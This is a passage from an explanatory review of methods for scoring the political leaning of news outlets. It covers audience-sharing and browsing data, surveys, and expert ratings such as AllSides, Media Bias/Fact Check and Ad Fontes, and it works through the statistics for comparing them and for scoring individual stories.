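The noise hardly matters for a popular domain but can badly distort the score of a rarely shared one. Suppose, for illustration, that each count is typically off by about 10 in either direction, and that a domain's score is its conservative shares minus its liberal shares, divided by the total. If liberals shared a domain 10,000 times and conservatives 5,000 times, errors of 10 leave its score at -0.33. If the true counts are 20 and 10, the true score is also -0.33, but the published counts could easily be 10 and 20, which would put the domain on the conservative side at +0.33.

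Noise can make small share counts negative, and replacing those negative counts with zero introduces a bias. If conservatives shared a domain 20 times and liberals never shared it, the noise would add, on average, about four liberal shares that never happened once negative values were replaced. With counts of 20 and 4, the domain's score is +0.67 instead of +1. This treatment of noise makes obscure partisan sites look more moderate than they are.

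When many links to the same domain are added up, positive and negative errors partly cancel out. The typical error in the total grows with the square root of the number of links, so if it is 10 for one link, it is about 100 for 100 links, not 1,000. If each link has hundreds of shares, that error is small compared with the total. If each has three, the true total is only 300, and the score is still unreliable. A researcher therefore needs to know how many shares each link received as well as how many links a domain has.

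### Placing politicians, users and outlets on one scale

All the methods above start with people whose politics are already on record. *News Sharing on Social Media* (Eady, Bonneau and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the positions of people and outlets at the same time, using only who shared what.

Researchers collected links from the Twitter accounts of 699 American political figures, mostly members of Congress, and from a random sample of 10,000 politically engaged users. They counted how often each person shared stories from each of 220 national news sites. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had shared 464 stories from Fox News and none from *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine. Bernie Sanders had shared one from Fox News and 71 from *The Nation*. Both had often shared the Washington Post, Cruz 156 times and Sanders 373 times. Without knowing either man's party, one could infer from these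 counts that Fox News and *The Nation* belong far apart politically and that the Post has a wide audience.

The model makes this inference for everyone at once. It assumes that people share more from outlets whose politics are close to their own:

Expected number of shares = exp(a + b - (u - m)²)

Here *a* is how much news the person shares, *b* is how popular the outlet is, *u* is the person's position on the scale and *m* is the outlet's. If the person and outlet are at the same position, the last term is zero. At a distance of 1, the expected number of shares falls to 37% of its value at distance 0, and at a distance of 2 to about 2%. The software estimates the positions that best fit the whole table of counts. The first two terms keep prolific posters and popular outlets from seeming partisan just because their counts are high.

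The equation depends only on distances, so it cannot determine where zero is or which end of the scale is left. Adding 5 to every position or reversing the scale would leave all the distances unchanged. Eady and colleagues therefore centre the outlets' positions on zero, and they check the results and flip the scale if necessary so that low values are liberal.

Politicians' positions on the scale show that it measures ideology, because their politics are known from other evidence, but they do not set its zero point. The researchers compared the scores of members of Congress with a standard measure of their voting records and found a correlation of 0.96. Much of this comes from the gap between the parties. Within each party, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

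The main version of the model does use some party information, since it assumes that Democratic politicians cluster around one position and Republicans around another. This helps to place politicians who share little news. Without this assumption, the two parties' distributions still overlapped by only 3%. The researchers also tested the method on 481 ordinary Twitter users who had answered a political survey, and the correlation between sharing and survey answers averaged 0.73.

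The cases where news sharing and voting records disagree are also informative. Voting records place four left-wing Democrats known as "the Squad", including Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, near the center of their party. Their news sharing places them to the left of 99% of Congress, which is closer to their reputation.

Zero is roughly the average outlet's score, so it depends on which outlets are listed. The 220 sites include more liberal outlets than conservative ones. Adding 100 small conservative sites would move the average to the right, and the New York Times would appear further left even if the same people shared it. The list also excludes local news. This avoids scores that mostly reflect where readers live, as DomainDemo's scores for local outlets do, but leaves those outlets unscored.

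The method can also count a share as a sign of ideology when the motive was different. For example, a politician may share an article because it praises them, whatever they think of the outlet. For each outlet, the model separately measures how poorly ideology predicts sharing. This measure is high for mainstream sites such as the New York Times and Fox News, whose positions are averages over a varied set of sharers.

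The choice of behaviour also affects the results. Eady and colleagues found many politically engaged users to the left of every member of Congress when they placed people by the news they shared, but found no such group when they placed the same users by the politicians they followed.

### Browsing records and surveys

Browsing panels include people who read the news but never post it. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2022) used browsing records from 6,890 Americans in YouGov's Pulse panel. Participants had also reported their party identification in surveys, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is a true independent and higher numbers are more Republican.

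For each site, the researchers calculated the mean partisanship of its visitors and the variance, which measures their spread around that mean. A site whose visitors are all independents has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0. A site visited equally by people at 1 and people at 7 also has a mean of 4, but a variance of 9. A single leaning score would be the same for both audiences.

Sites whose audiences had a wider political spread tended to get better reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to assess news sites. After the researchers adjusted for mean partisanship, the correlation was 0.38 when they counted each visitor once and 0.22 when they counted page views.

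As with sharing, a few heavy users can dominate a score based on page views. Even when each visitor counts once, chance has a large effect in a panel of this size. A site that 1% of Americans visit would have about 69 visitors among the 6,890 panelists, and a site that 0.1% visit would have about 7. If visitors' partisanship typically varies by about 2 points around the mean, the margin of error for the first site's mean is about half a point either way. For the second it is about 1.5 points, a quarter of the whole scale. Browsing panels are therefore good for well-known outlets but poor for the thousands of small sites that sharing data can cover.

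Survey answers can be turned into scores too. Putting Pew's figures for CNN, 48% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, into the DomainDemo formula gives (20 - 48) ÷ (20 + 48), or -0.41. For Fox News, with 57% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats, the result is +0.52. (Pew does not publish these scores. They are a new calculation from its percentages.)

On this measure, CNN falls on the left-leaning side of the -0.33 cut-off that Yang used, but its DomainDemo score puts it in the centre. The formula and cut-off are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

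Survey answers are limited by memory, and people may also be more willing to name outlets that suit their side. The Facebook researchers add in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* that political events can affect who responds to a survey and how strongly they describe their views. Surveys cover short lists of outlets, so they are most useful for checking other scores for a few dozen major brands.

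### Circular scores

When researchers know nothing about a user's politics, they can guess from the outlets the user follows or shares. MIT's Digital Media Survey, according to its methodology page, averages outlet scores from Robertson and colleagues for each person. Someone who follows only the New York Times (-0.15) and Fox News (+0.40) gets a score of +0.125. Garimella and colleagues did much the same with the outlets that Twitter users shared, using the Facebook scores.

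This is a reasonable way to describe a person's news diet, and neither project went on to score outlets from the results. Doing so would be circular, because the users' scores already depend on the outlets' scores.

When researchers estimate people's politics from the sites they share, then score a site from its sharers, an error in the site's original score can carry over to the new one. Suppose a site with an entirely Democratic audience is mistakenly scored +0.4, and a thousand people share it. Half of them share nothing else, so each gets a score of +0.4. The other half also share an outlet correctly scored -0.4, so each averages zero. The site's new score is the average across all its sharers, +0.2, which seems to confirm that it leans right although every sharer is a Democrat. If none of them had shared anything else, the new score would have been +0.4, the same as the original mistake.

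One remedy is to exclude an outlet when scoring the people who share it. In the example, the 500 people who share both outlets would get -0.4 from the other outlet, the remaining 500 would have no score, and the outlet being scored would correctly come out at -0.4. This works only if the other outlets' scores are right. It also measures which outlets the same people share, which may reflect a common subject, such as Oklahoma or basketball, rather than politics.

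Circularity can be partial and hard to notice. Barberá (2016), in *Less is more?*, trained a model to predict the party of any American Twitter user. It was trained on real party registrations, obtained by matching accounts to voter records in 15 states, which succeeded for 13.2% of the Twitter users there. But its inputs included which of about 62,000 verified accounts a person followed, and verified accounts include news outlets. If the model labels someone a Republican partly because they follow Fox News, that person is not independent evidence that Fox News has a Republican audience. Removing news outlets from the inputs would solve this for scores based on following, though people's other choices may still be related to their news habits.

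Media Bias Monitor could have the same problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether Facebook used the news pages people follow to decide who is liberal. If it did, its categories already contain part of what the scores are meant to measure.

Eady and colleagues' model also infers the political positions of users and outlets from the same links, but it does not start with outlet scores that it could simply reproduce. The pattern it finds might reflect something other than ideology, such as an interest in business news, so the comparison with voting records and survey answers is important. Voter files, candidate retweets and stated ideology avoid circularity because they provide evidence about people's politics that does not come from their choice of news.

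### The methods compared

| Method | Evidence of people's politics | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakshy and colleagues | Ideology stated on Facebook profiles | Average of sharers for each story, then of stories for each site | Overrepresents people who declare their politics; no baseline |
| Robertson and colleagues | Party registration | Difference between the parties' sharing rates, divided by their sum | Misses states without party registration |
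| Berkman Klein Center | Retweets of candidates | Comparison of what each candidate's supporters share | Overrepresents political enthusiasts |
| Media Bias Monitor | Facebook's advertising categories | Audience shares weighted from -2 to +2 | Unknown classification method; no baseline; poor matches to domains |
| Buntain and colleagues | Facebook data with noise added | Scores recovered from blurred counts | Unreliable for rarely shared domains |
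| Eady and colleagues | Sharing patterns, checked against votes and surveys | Joint estimate of people and outlets | Can mistake other motives for ideology; zero depends on the list of outlets |
| Bhadani and colleagues | Party identification in a survey | Mean and variance of a site's visitors | Too few visitors for small sites |
| News-use surveys, such as Pew's | Party identification in a survey | Comparison of the parties' reported use | Faulty memory; short list of outlets |

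## Do the scores agree with expert ratings?

Researchers can check audience-based scores against the judgement of people who have examined the outlets themselves. Three American organisations publish the best-known ratings of news sites. How to interpret agreement with these ratings depends on what the raters read and how they turn it into a label.

### How the raters work

Under Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, last updated in August 2026, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full news stories from each source, and more if the source is large or inconsistent. They also look at its ownership, its editorial policies and what others have reported about it. Staff, contractors and volunteers contribute research, but one primary editor makes the final decision.

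The reviewers score each source from -10 (left) to +10 (right) in four categories. The economic system it favours and its social values count for 35% each. Balance in straight news reporting counts for 15%, and bias in opinion pieces and emotional language for another 15%. Take a source that scores -2.5 on economics, -7.5 on social values, -5 on news reporting and 0 on opinion:

Score = (0.35 × -2.5) + (0.35 × -7.5) + (0.15 × -5) + (0.15 × 0) = -4.25

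That makes it Left-Center, the category from -4.9 to -2.0. Scores between -1.9 and +1.9 count as Least Biased. With these weights, a source whose news stories promoted only left-wing views would score just 1.5 points further left for it, and would still be Least Biased if it scored zero on everything else. Such a source is unlikely to exist, but the example shows that the label depends more on the positions a source promotes than on how it reports the news. Media Bias/Fact Check has used this system only since January 2025, so older studies use labels from an earlier method.

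People produce AllSides' ratings, although Yang and colleagues describe them as algorithmic. In an Editorial Review, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right look at an outlet's homepage, headlines and articles from up to six months back. After discussion, each picks a number from -6 to +6. The outlet's score is a weighted average of these numbers, but the panel can override it if everyone present agrees on a different number. Scores within one point of zero are Center, scores of three or more in either direction are Left or Right, and those in between are Lean Left or Lean Right.

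AllSides also runs Blind Bias Surveys, in which members of the public rate articles without knowing where they come from. It averages the answers within each political group and then across the groups, so that a surplus of liberal respondents does not skew the result. In August and September 2025, 543 people rated material from five outlets, including AllSides itself. AllSides has rated some outlets using only a single reviewer, with no panel or survey, and calls this its lowest level of analysis.

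The word "algorithmic" may come from AllSides' own publicity. *Bing News Bias Analysis, 2025*, an AllSides report (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025), describes a patented system that uses "wisdom-of-the-crowd" technology. The calculation averages people's opinions, so a comparison with AllSides is a check against human judgement. Calling it an algorithm makes the comparison look like a check of one computed score against another.

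Ad Fontes Media has the most uniform procedure. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a staff of 40 analysts who work in groups of three, one each from the left, centre and right. All three score the same article separately on a scale from -42 to +42. If their scores fall within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article and may change their scores. If they still can't agree, the article goes to a second panel. An outlet needs at least 15 rated articles, which staff choose for their prominence on the page or their reach.

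Otero and colleagues give the more biased articles extra weight when they combine them. The company keeps its actual weights secret, but suppose analysts score 12 of a site's articles at 0 and three at -20. The plain average is -4, and counting the three slanted articles twice would move it to -6.7. Because of this weighting, opinion pages can determine an outlet's position. Otero and colleagues say the New York Times skews left and the Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections.

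The organisations also define political leaning differently, so they could place the same outlet in three different positions without any of them making a mistake. AllSides tries to capture how the average American would judge an outlet. Ad Fontes defines its scale by the policy positions of current American elected officials, so its centre moves when the parties' positions change. Media Bias/Fact Check uses a list of ideologies that runs from communism to laissez-faire capitalism.

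### Comparing two rankings

A score of -0.3 on DomainDemo's scale has no equivalent on a scale from -42 to +42, so researchers compare the order in which the two scales rank the same outlets. Rank correlation measures how closely the orders match, from +1 for the same order to -1 for the exact reverse.

Here are five imaginary outlets, ranked from left to right by their audiences and by raters:

| Outlet | Audience-based score | Audience rank | Raters' score | Raters' rank | Squared difference in rank |
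|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.60 | 1 | -4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | -0.20 | 2 | -1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | -0.10 | 3 | -2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | +0.10 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| E | +0.70 | 5 | +5 | 5 | 0 |

With *n* outlets and no ties, Spearman's formula is:

Rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² - 1))

The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 - 12 ÷ 120, or 0.90. The two rankings differ only in whether B or C is further left.

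Labels such as "lean left" create ties, because many outlets share one. Suppose audience scores rank five outlets from A on the left to E on the right, and raters call A and B left, C centre, and D and E right. The labels are consistent with the ranking, but the correlation is only 0.95 because they don't distinguish A from B or D from E. Correlations with labels are therefore slightly lower than correlations with finely graded scores, even when the raters agree with the audience ranking.

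### What the comparisons found

Yang and colleagues compared the DomainDemo scores with seven other measures:

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Three other audience-based scores | 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check labels (2,986 domains) | 0.77 |
| AllSides labels (189 domains) | 0.74 |
| AllSides community ratings | 0.61 |
| Crowd workers' ratings | 0.49 |

The audience-based scores agree closely with one another, as earlier ones did. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.96 (based on the scores themselves, not their order) between Robertson and colleagues' 2018 scores and the most widely used alternative. Such agreement is good evidence that the scores are reliable, meaning that another team with another set of users would get much the same ranking. It is weak evidence that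 they measure what outlets publish, because every audience-based method can make the same mistake, such as scoring a local paper as left-wing only because it serves a Democratic city.

Within DomainDemo, the scores based on inferred party and those based on registered party correlate at 0.917. They agree no better than scores from different research teams, which is a little surprising because both versions come from one panel. One likely reason is that the registration version leaves out voters in states without party registration, so each score is based on fewer sharers.

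The two sets of professional labels give almost the same result, 0.74 and 0.77. The AllSides figure is based on only 189 domains, and its margin of error runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.80, so the difference means little.

The AllSides community ratings are votes by visitors to its website. AllSides gives good reasons for not using them to set its labels. Voters can see the outlet's name, its current label and how others have voted, and nobody adjusts the totals for the voters' politics. If most people voting on a left-wing outlet are liberals, they may call it centrist because it matches their own views. A correlation of 0.61 between these votes and the audience scores therefore depends as much on who votes as on the scores themselves.

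*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) describes how Robertson and colleagues used crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated a subset of the websites in the team's dataset on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Quick judgements of whole websites are cheap to collect, but they depend heavily on whether the worker knows the site.

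### Why agreement with raters is lower

The fall from above 0.9 to about 0.75 could be due to error in the audience data, the ratings or both. Yang and colleagues instead favour the explanation that an outlet's audience and its content are different things, so measures of them shouldn't match perfectly. Knowing how well expert raters agree with one another helps to decide between these explanations, because no score can agree closely with ratings that are mostly noise.

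Some of the best evidence comes from Braghieri and colleagues, who hired two raters with graduate degrees to independently score 3,759 American news articles on a seven-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. The raters saw only each article's title and text, and considered its language, political position and choice of issues. The work took about six months.

The correlation between the two experts' ratings was 0.56, and the rank correlation was 0.49. The experts disagreed about the direction of an article's slant only 6% of the time. In those cases a research assistant read the article and replaced the rating he disagreed with, which raised the correlation to 0.72. Some of that rise was automatic, because the assistant was removing the worst conflicts. Still, the experts agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers did in an earlier study by Peterson, Goel and Iyengar,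 where the correlation was 0.23.

These figures are for single articles. Ratings of outlets should be more consistent, because errors partly cancel out when raters read several articles. How much they cancel depends on how many articles and raters there are, and on how much an outlet's articles differ from one another. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variation in slant is among articles from the same outlet.

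These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how closely an outlet's average rating tracks its true average slant. If the total variation in slant among articles is 100 units, 30 are differences between outlets and 70 are differences within them. A correlation of 0.56 between two raters implies about 79 units of noise in each rating, because 100 ÷ 179 is 0.56. If six people rate seven articles, the error in the outlet's average is 70 ÷ 7 + 79 ÷ 42, or about 12 units. The correlation between that average and the outlet's true average slant is then the square root of 30 ÷ (30 + 12), or 0.85.

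| Articles and raters per outlet | Estimated correlation with the outlet's true average slant |
|---|---|
| 5 articles, 1 rater | 0.71 |
| 7 articles, 6 raters | 0.85 |
| 15 articles, 3 raters | 0.91 |

(These estimates are original and appear in none of the studies. They assume that raters pick articles at random and make independent errors.)

The first row matches the minimum reading at Media Bias/Fact Check if one person does it. The middle row matches a procedure AllSides (2026) recently introduced, in which six reviewers separately rate seven articles and 15 headlines. The last row matches the minimum at Ad Fontes. Because they read so few articles, even careful raters would often put outlets in slightly the wrong order.

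A measure based on far more text avoids most of that problem. Braghieri and colleagues averaged their language model's article scores for each of about 100 large outlets, and these averages correlated at 0.87 with the Facebook audience scores of Bakshy and colleagues. The agreement is impressive because the articles date from 2019 and the Facebook data from 2014 and 2015.

Ordinary rating error could account for much of the drop in correlation, without any serious fault in the audience data. For example, an audience score might have a correlation of 0.87 with an outlet's true slant, and a panel's rating of seven articles might have a correlation of 0.85 with it. If their errors are unrelated, the two should have a correlation of about 0.74 with each other (0.87 × 0.85). Yang and colleagues found this correlation for AllSides. The exact match is a coincidence, because most of AllSides' labels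 come from other procedures and Yang and colleagues used rank correlation.

The same calculation predicts 0.62 for Media Bias/Fact Check, well below the actual 0.77. Its reviewers probably read more than the minimum and learn something from the other evidence they consider. Its list may also contain more strongly partisan sites than the group of 100 large outlets, which would make outlets easier to rank. An outlet's reputation may also influence the reviewers. If reputation also affects who shares the outlet's links, ratings and audience scores could agree for a reason unrelated to its articles.

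Yang and colleagues' explanation is still partly right, since 0.87 is short of a perfect 1. News agency stories are the clearest example of how an audience's leaning can differ from the content's slant. When outlets with different slants publish an identical agency story, Braghieri and colleagues give each copy the same slant score, but the copies attract different partisan audiences. Whole outlets can show the same difference. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* gives the example of Politico and CBS News, both rated centre-left. On Twitter, Politico's American audience was mostly left-leaning, while people from both sides shared CBS News.

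DomainDemo's scores also differ from expert ratings because, unlike the Facebook scores and the text measure, they count links to recipes and sports results, which raters mostly ignore.

The text measure depends on human judgement, because the model learned from two experts who both describe themselves as weakly liberal. To check for a shared bias, Braghieri and colleagues compared the model's scores for 512 articles with those of Ad Fontes, whose panels always include someone from the right, and found a correlation of 0.83. The experts' politics therefore probably had little effect on how the articles ranked from left to right, but could still have shifted the whole scale in one direction.

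### What a high correlation leaves open

Rank correlation does not depend on where zero is. If every audience score in the five-outlet example fell by 0.3, the order would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.90. But with cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33, the number of left-leaning outlets would rise from one to three. Even a perfect correlation with raters would not show that a researcher has put the boundary between left and centre in the right place.

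It also doesn't measure the distance between outlets. Robertson and colleagues' audience scores and Budak and colleagues' article ratings both put the New York Times to the left of Fox News, but the gap is 0.55 on the first scale and 0.16 on the second.

A high correlation can also come mainly from the outlets that are easiest to place. Suppose that three of ten outlets are far left, three are far right and four are mainstream, and that the audience data and the raters agree on the six partisan outlets but put the four mainstream ones in opposite orders. The squared rank differences for those four are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 - 120 ÷ 990, or 0.88. That figure alone would suggest that the scores work well, even though they would be misleading for comparing the New York Times with its mainstream competitors.

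Nothing suggests that the real scores are that bad, but broad labels make it hard to test how well the scores order mainstream outlets. In the list that Weinzierl and Mastrine used in September 2025, CNN, ABC News, CBS News, NBC News, USA Today, the Washington Post and the Independent are all Lean Left, so we can't use AllSides' labels to check whether audience data put these seven in the right order. Numerical ratings would be better for this, as would a separate correlation for mainstream outlets.

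The comparisons are also limited to outlets that someone chose to rate. The Media Bias/Fact Check comparison includes 2.3% of the domains in DomainDemo, and the AllSides comparison about 0.15%. Many of the remaining domains aren't news sites, but many others are small and local news sites, whose audience scores are the least certain. Otero and colleagues choose outlets by their reach, from lists of sources and at users' request, so they are more likely to rate well-known sites than obscure ones. The correlation of 0.77 among rated outlets may be higher than it would be among the others.

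How researchers match labels to domains can also affect the apparent agreement. AllSides rates the Wall Street Journal's news and opinion sections separately, and its 2025 list rated the news section Center. DomainDemo has one score for all of wsj.com, so researchers comparing it with AllSides must choose one of the two AllSides ratings or combine them.

### Are expert ratings the right standard?

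Some researchers reject the idea that expert ratings are the standard audience scores have to match, which is what calling these comparisons "validation" implies. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* accepts that judging content is a sensible way to measure bias, but criticises how rating organisations do it, because small editorial teams make the decisions, outsiders can't see how, and the results may reflect the raters' own politics. The method is also hard to extend to thousands of outlets or to countries the raters know less well.

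Expert labels can be badly wrong. When AllSides tested its new review procedure on The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site, in December 2025, the site's rating moved directly from Lean Right to Left, with a score of -3.57. Since Lean Right begins at +1, the rating moved at least 4.57 points on a 12-point scale. Four of the six reviewers, including people from both left and right, rated the site Left, and the other two rated it Lean Left. Although a site's coverage can change, a shift that large suggests the old label had been out of date for some time. Anyone who had used the old label to test an audience-based score would have counted a left-leaning result as an error.

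A change in an outlet's rating can also look like a change in which outlets a news aggregator features. The share of articles in the "Top Stories" section of Bing News, Microsoft's news aggregator, that came from outlets AllSides rated Left rose from 4% in 2023 to 18% in 2025. Weinzierl and Mastrine explain that AllSides had moved the Associated Press from Lean Left to Left in between, and that the Associated Press supplied 14% of the articles in 2025. Without the new rating, the Left share would have been about 4% again. The change also put the Associated Press in the same category as HuffPost, and further left than CNN. AllSides had rated it Center in the older ratings that Chen and colleagues used.

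Other critics doubt that political bias is the most useful thing to rate. An expert quoted by Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, argued that the quality of reporting, writing and editing also matters. The same expert said that rating local news for bias makes little sense because local outlets respond to communities with different politics. Two of the experts in the article did praise the published methods of AllSides and Ad Fontes, though.

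People also disagree about what fair coverage is. Columbia Journalism Review, in an article on companies that track bias, cites a survey in which 76% of American adults, but only 44% of journalists, said that journalists should always try to cover every side equally. This matters because raters treat missing viewpoints as evidence of slant. One reviewer of The Bulwark, for example, objected that an article on the Trump administration's security strategy contained no right-leaning perspectives. Someone who thinks journalists should leave out weak arguments might consider the same article well edited.

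The raters concede much of this. Media Bias/Fact Check states that no accepted scientific formula for political bias exists and calls its ratings "structured human assessments". It argues that fixed categories, published reasons and corrections make those judgements more consistent. Otero and colleagues warn that an outlet in the middle of their chart isn't necessarily the best or most neutral, since it can land there by mixing far-left and far-right material. In response to the charge of personal bias, they point to their three-person panels, whose scores typically differ by about three points on the 84-point scale. This close agreement may overstate how much the analysts agree independently, because they sometimes revise their scores after a discussion.

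AllSides treats bias as subjective. If bias is a matter of how people perceive the news, a balanced sample of Americans is the right authority and no expert can overrule it. This position is coherent, but it makes the ratings a measure of public perception as much as of content. It also makes them a weaker independent test of audience-based scores, because the public's view of an outlet helps determine who reads and shares it. AllSides hides the outlet's name in its surveys for this reason, but not in most of its panel reviews. Its panels may also consult academic data when they override a score, and that data could include research on audiences.

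Ratings by people who read the articles are still more direct evidence about content, especially when the raters don't know the source and several of them read the same material. Researchers have no agreed standard, but they can repeat an analysis with different measures to see whether the result changes. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* averaged several indices of websites' politics, including audience-based scores and crowd workers' ratings, then repeated the analysis with individual indices. The results confirmed its main finding, that the politics of a user's location affected search results more than that of their search and browsing history.

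## What does one number per outlet hide?

Braghieri and colleagues estimate that most of the variation in slant among American news articles is between articles from the same outlet, but an audience-based score gives every article from a domain the same number. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green and colleagues examined how much this matters by computing story-level scores, which apply the audience method to individual articles.

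### Two ways to score zero

Green and colleagues begin with an imaginary outlet that two left-leaning and two right-leaning users read. The outlet looks neutral, but the users see only the stories that accounts they follow choose to share. One account shares stories that suit the left and the other shares stories that suit the right, so no story reaches both sides.

Some numbers show why a domain score can't detect this. Suppose two outlets each publish ten stories, the two parties are the same size, and 100 different people share each story:

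| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories 1 to 5 | 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans share each (score 0) | 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans share each (score -0.8) |
| Stories 6 to 10 | 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans share each (score 0) | 10 Democrats and 90 Republicans share each (score +0.8) |
| Whole domain | 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans (score 0) | 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans (score 0) |

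Outlet A has one mixed audience and outlet B has two separate ones, but their domain scores are identical. Measuring the spread of each site's audience, as Bhadani and colleagues did with browsing records, wouldn't distinguish them either, because both outlets have 500 people from each party. Distinguishing them requires data on individual stories.

Green and colleagues warn that domain scores can therefore "mistake heterogeneity for moderation". They use the term "curation bubble" for a group of users who share and see material from many sources that has a consistent appeal, which need not be political. Taylor Swift fans, for example, will share an article about her from the sports network ESPN.

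### Why moderate scores hide the most

An outlet can score close to -1 only if Democrats account for nearly all shares of nearly all its stories. If every story gets the same number of shares, an outlet with a score of -0.9 can have at most 5% of its stories shared only by Republicans, compared with up to half for an outlet with a score of zero.

In an appendix, Green and colleagues count the possible sharing patterns for an outlet with 15 stories, each shared 15 times. Only one pattern, in which Democrats make all 225 shares, gives a score of -1. More than five million patterns give a score of about zero. Moderate scores therefore leave more room for variation between stories, but real outlets with such scores could still publish mainly stories that both sides share. The researchers needed data on actual sharing to find out whether they do.

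### What the Twitter and Facebook data show

The Twitter data cover political links shared in 2017 and 2018 by a panel of more than 1.6 million accounts matched to voter records. The Facebook data run from January 2017 to February 2021 and include views, clicks and reactions as well as shares. Facebook assigned users to five ideological groups based on the political pages they followed, then supplied counts of these interactions for each group, with random noise added. On both platforms, a story's score is the average political leaning of the people who interacted with it.

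Story-level scores would vary even if all of an outlet's stories had the same kind of audience, because a few dozen sharers are a small sample. Green and colleagues therefore worked out how far each score could stray by chance. Shares of New York Times stories on Twitter had an average score of -0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.59. For a Times story with *n* shares, the expected range at the 99% level is:

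-0.59 ± 2.57 × 0.59 ÷ √n

One editorial, which criticised a court decision on voter registration, had 75 shares and a score of -0.72. This is within its expected range of -0.76 to -0.41, so its audience could be a typical Times audience. Another editorial, which condemned the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares and a score of +0.25, far outside its expected range of -0.70 to -0.47. To avoid counting trivial differences, the researchers also widened every range by 0.1 in each direction.

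The share of stories that still fell outside the range varied greatly among outlets, as Green and colleagues report:

| Outlet | Stories with an unusual audience, Twitter | Stories with an unusual audience, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3% | 15% |
| New York Times | 5% | 21% |
| Reason, a libertarian magazine | 13% | 57% |
| RT, a Russian state broadcaster | 14% | 77% |
| Wall Street Journal | 21% | 91% |
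| Mediaite, a site that mainly posts political video clips | 39% | 95% |

Across all the domains, stories with unusual audiences were more common the closer an outlet's score was to zero. After adjusting for the number of stories and shares, the researchers' model predicts that the proportion of such stories on Twitter is about 20 percentage points lower for an outlet at -0.5 or +0.5 than for one at zero. For Facebook shares, the difference is about 49 points.

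The New York Times scores near the middle in DomainDemo, yet few of its stories on Twitter had an unusual audience. A moderate DomainDemo score therefore doesn't prove that an outlet has two separate audiences.

Much of the gap between the platforms comes from the amount of data. A Times story with ten shares on Twitter would count as unusual only if its score were above about -0.01. It could not count as unusually far left, because the scale ends at -1. Every Facebook story in the study had at least 1,000 shares, and with the same spread among sharers, a difference of 0.15 would be enough. The Twitter figures therefore leave out many real differences. The Facebook figures include more of them but cover only very popular stories, which may not be typical of an outlet.

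In the Facebook data, stories had more extreme scores than domains, whether the scores were based on shares, reactions, clicks or views. The public actions, sharing and reacting, produced more extreme scores than clicks and views did.

### What story-level scores measure

The test for unusual audiences treats each share as a separate event, but people often share a story because someone they follow has shared it. If a prominent Republican happens to post a story first, mostly Republicans may see it and pass it on. Two very similar stories could get different scores this way, so Green and colleagues needed to check whether the scores reflected the stories themselves.

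Nine graduate students and postdocs judged whether stories from the Twitter data would appeal more to Democrats, more to Republicans or to both equally. Each person rated 500 stories from a sample of 1,000. They saw the headline and, where available, a summary, and could open the full article. The researchers dropped one rater who often disagreed with the others and averaged the remaining ratings.

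These averages correlated at 0.75 with the story-level scores and at 0.55 with the domain scores. Story-level scores, which reflect who shared each story, explained about 55% of the variation in the ratings on their own. Adding domain scores, which reflect the outlet's usual audience, raised this only to 57%.

The comparison is somewhat biased against domain scores, though. The researchers picked more stories whose two scores were far apart, so that the raters could not rely on an outlet's reputation. Domain scores would probably do better on a random sample.

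The raters also judged a story's appeal, which is different from its slant. For example, The Wall Street Journal's domain score on Twitter is -0.34, but its stories with at least 250 shares scored from -0.71 to +0.54. A report on the "awkward exile" of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, was at the Democratic end, and a piece headlined "Who Paid for the 'Trump Dossier'?" was at the Republican end.

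Most of the ten stories with the most Republican audiences were conservative opinion pieces. The ten with the most Democratic audiences were all news reports that happened to be bad for Republicans, such as one on the cost of the military's space in Trump Tower. The Republican list also includes a story about American consumer confidence reaching a 14-year high, which was good news for the party in power, however neutrally the newspaper reported it.

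A story-level score is therefore a better guide than a domain score to who finds an article appealing or useful, but it still doesn't directly measure the article's slant.

### Why people share outlets they distrust

Scoring each story instead of each domain makes Republicans' sharing look more conservative. Green and colleagues looked at people they call "unlikely Democrats", whom DomainDemo would count as Republicans. On average, 28% of this group's political sharing was to the right of zero using domain scores, compared with 39.1% using story scores. The share to the right of +0.5 rose from 1.5% to 7.3%.

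Some of these people seemed to be sharing left-leaning news but were picking stories that appealed to the right from outlets with left-leaning audiences. Most of the group's sharing was still left of zero even when scored by story, partly because this scale has no baseline.

Part of the rise may be an artefact, because each person's sharing is measured using story scores that include their own shares. Suppose someone with a position of +0.8 shares a story that nine other people have shared, and those nine average -0.08. The story's score is (0.8 - 0.72) ÷ 10, or just above zero, so it counts as right-leaning only because that person shared it. One share has almost no effect on the score of a domain with thousands of shares. Leaving out each person's own shares when scoring the stories they posted would show how much this matters.

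People have good reason to share a politically useful story from an outlet they distrust. Green and colleagues cite research suggesting that politically favourable information is more credible when it comes from a neutral or opposing source. For example, a Republican who wants to convince others that a Democrat has behaved badly may be more persuasive sharing a New York Times report than a Breitbart one.

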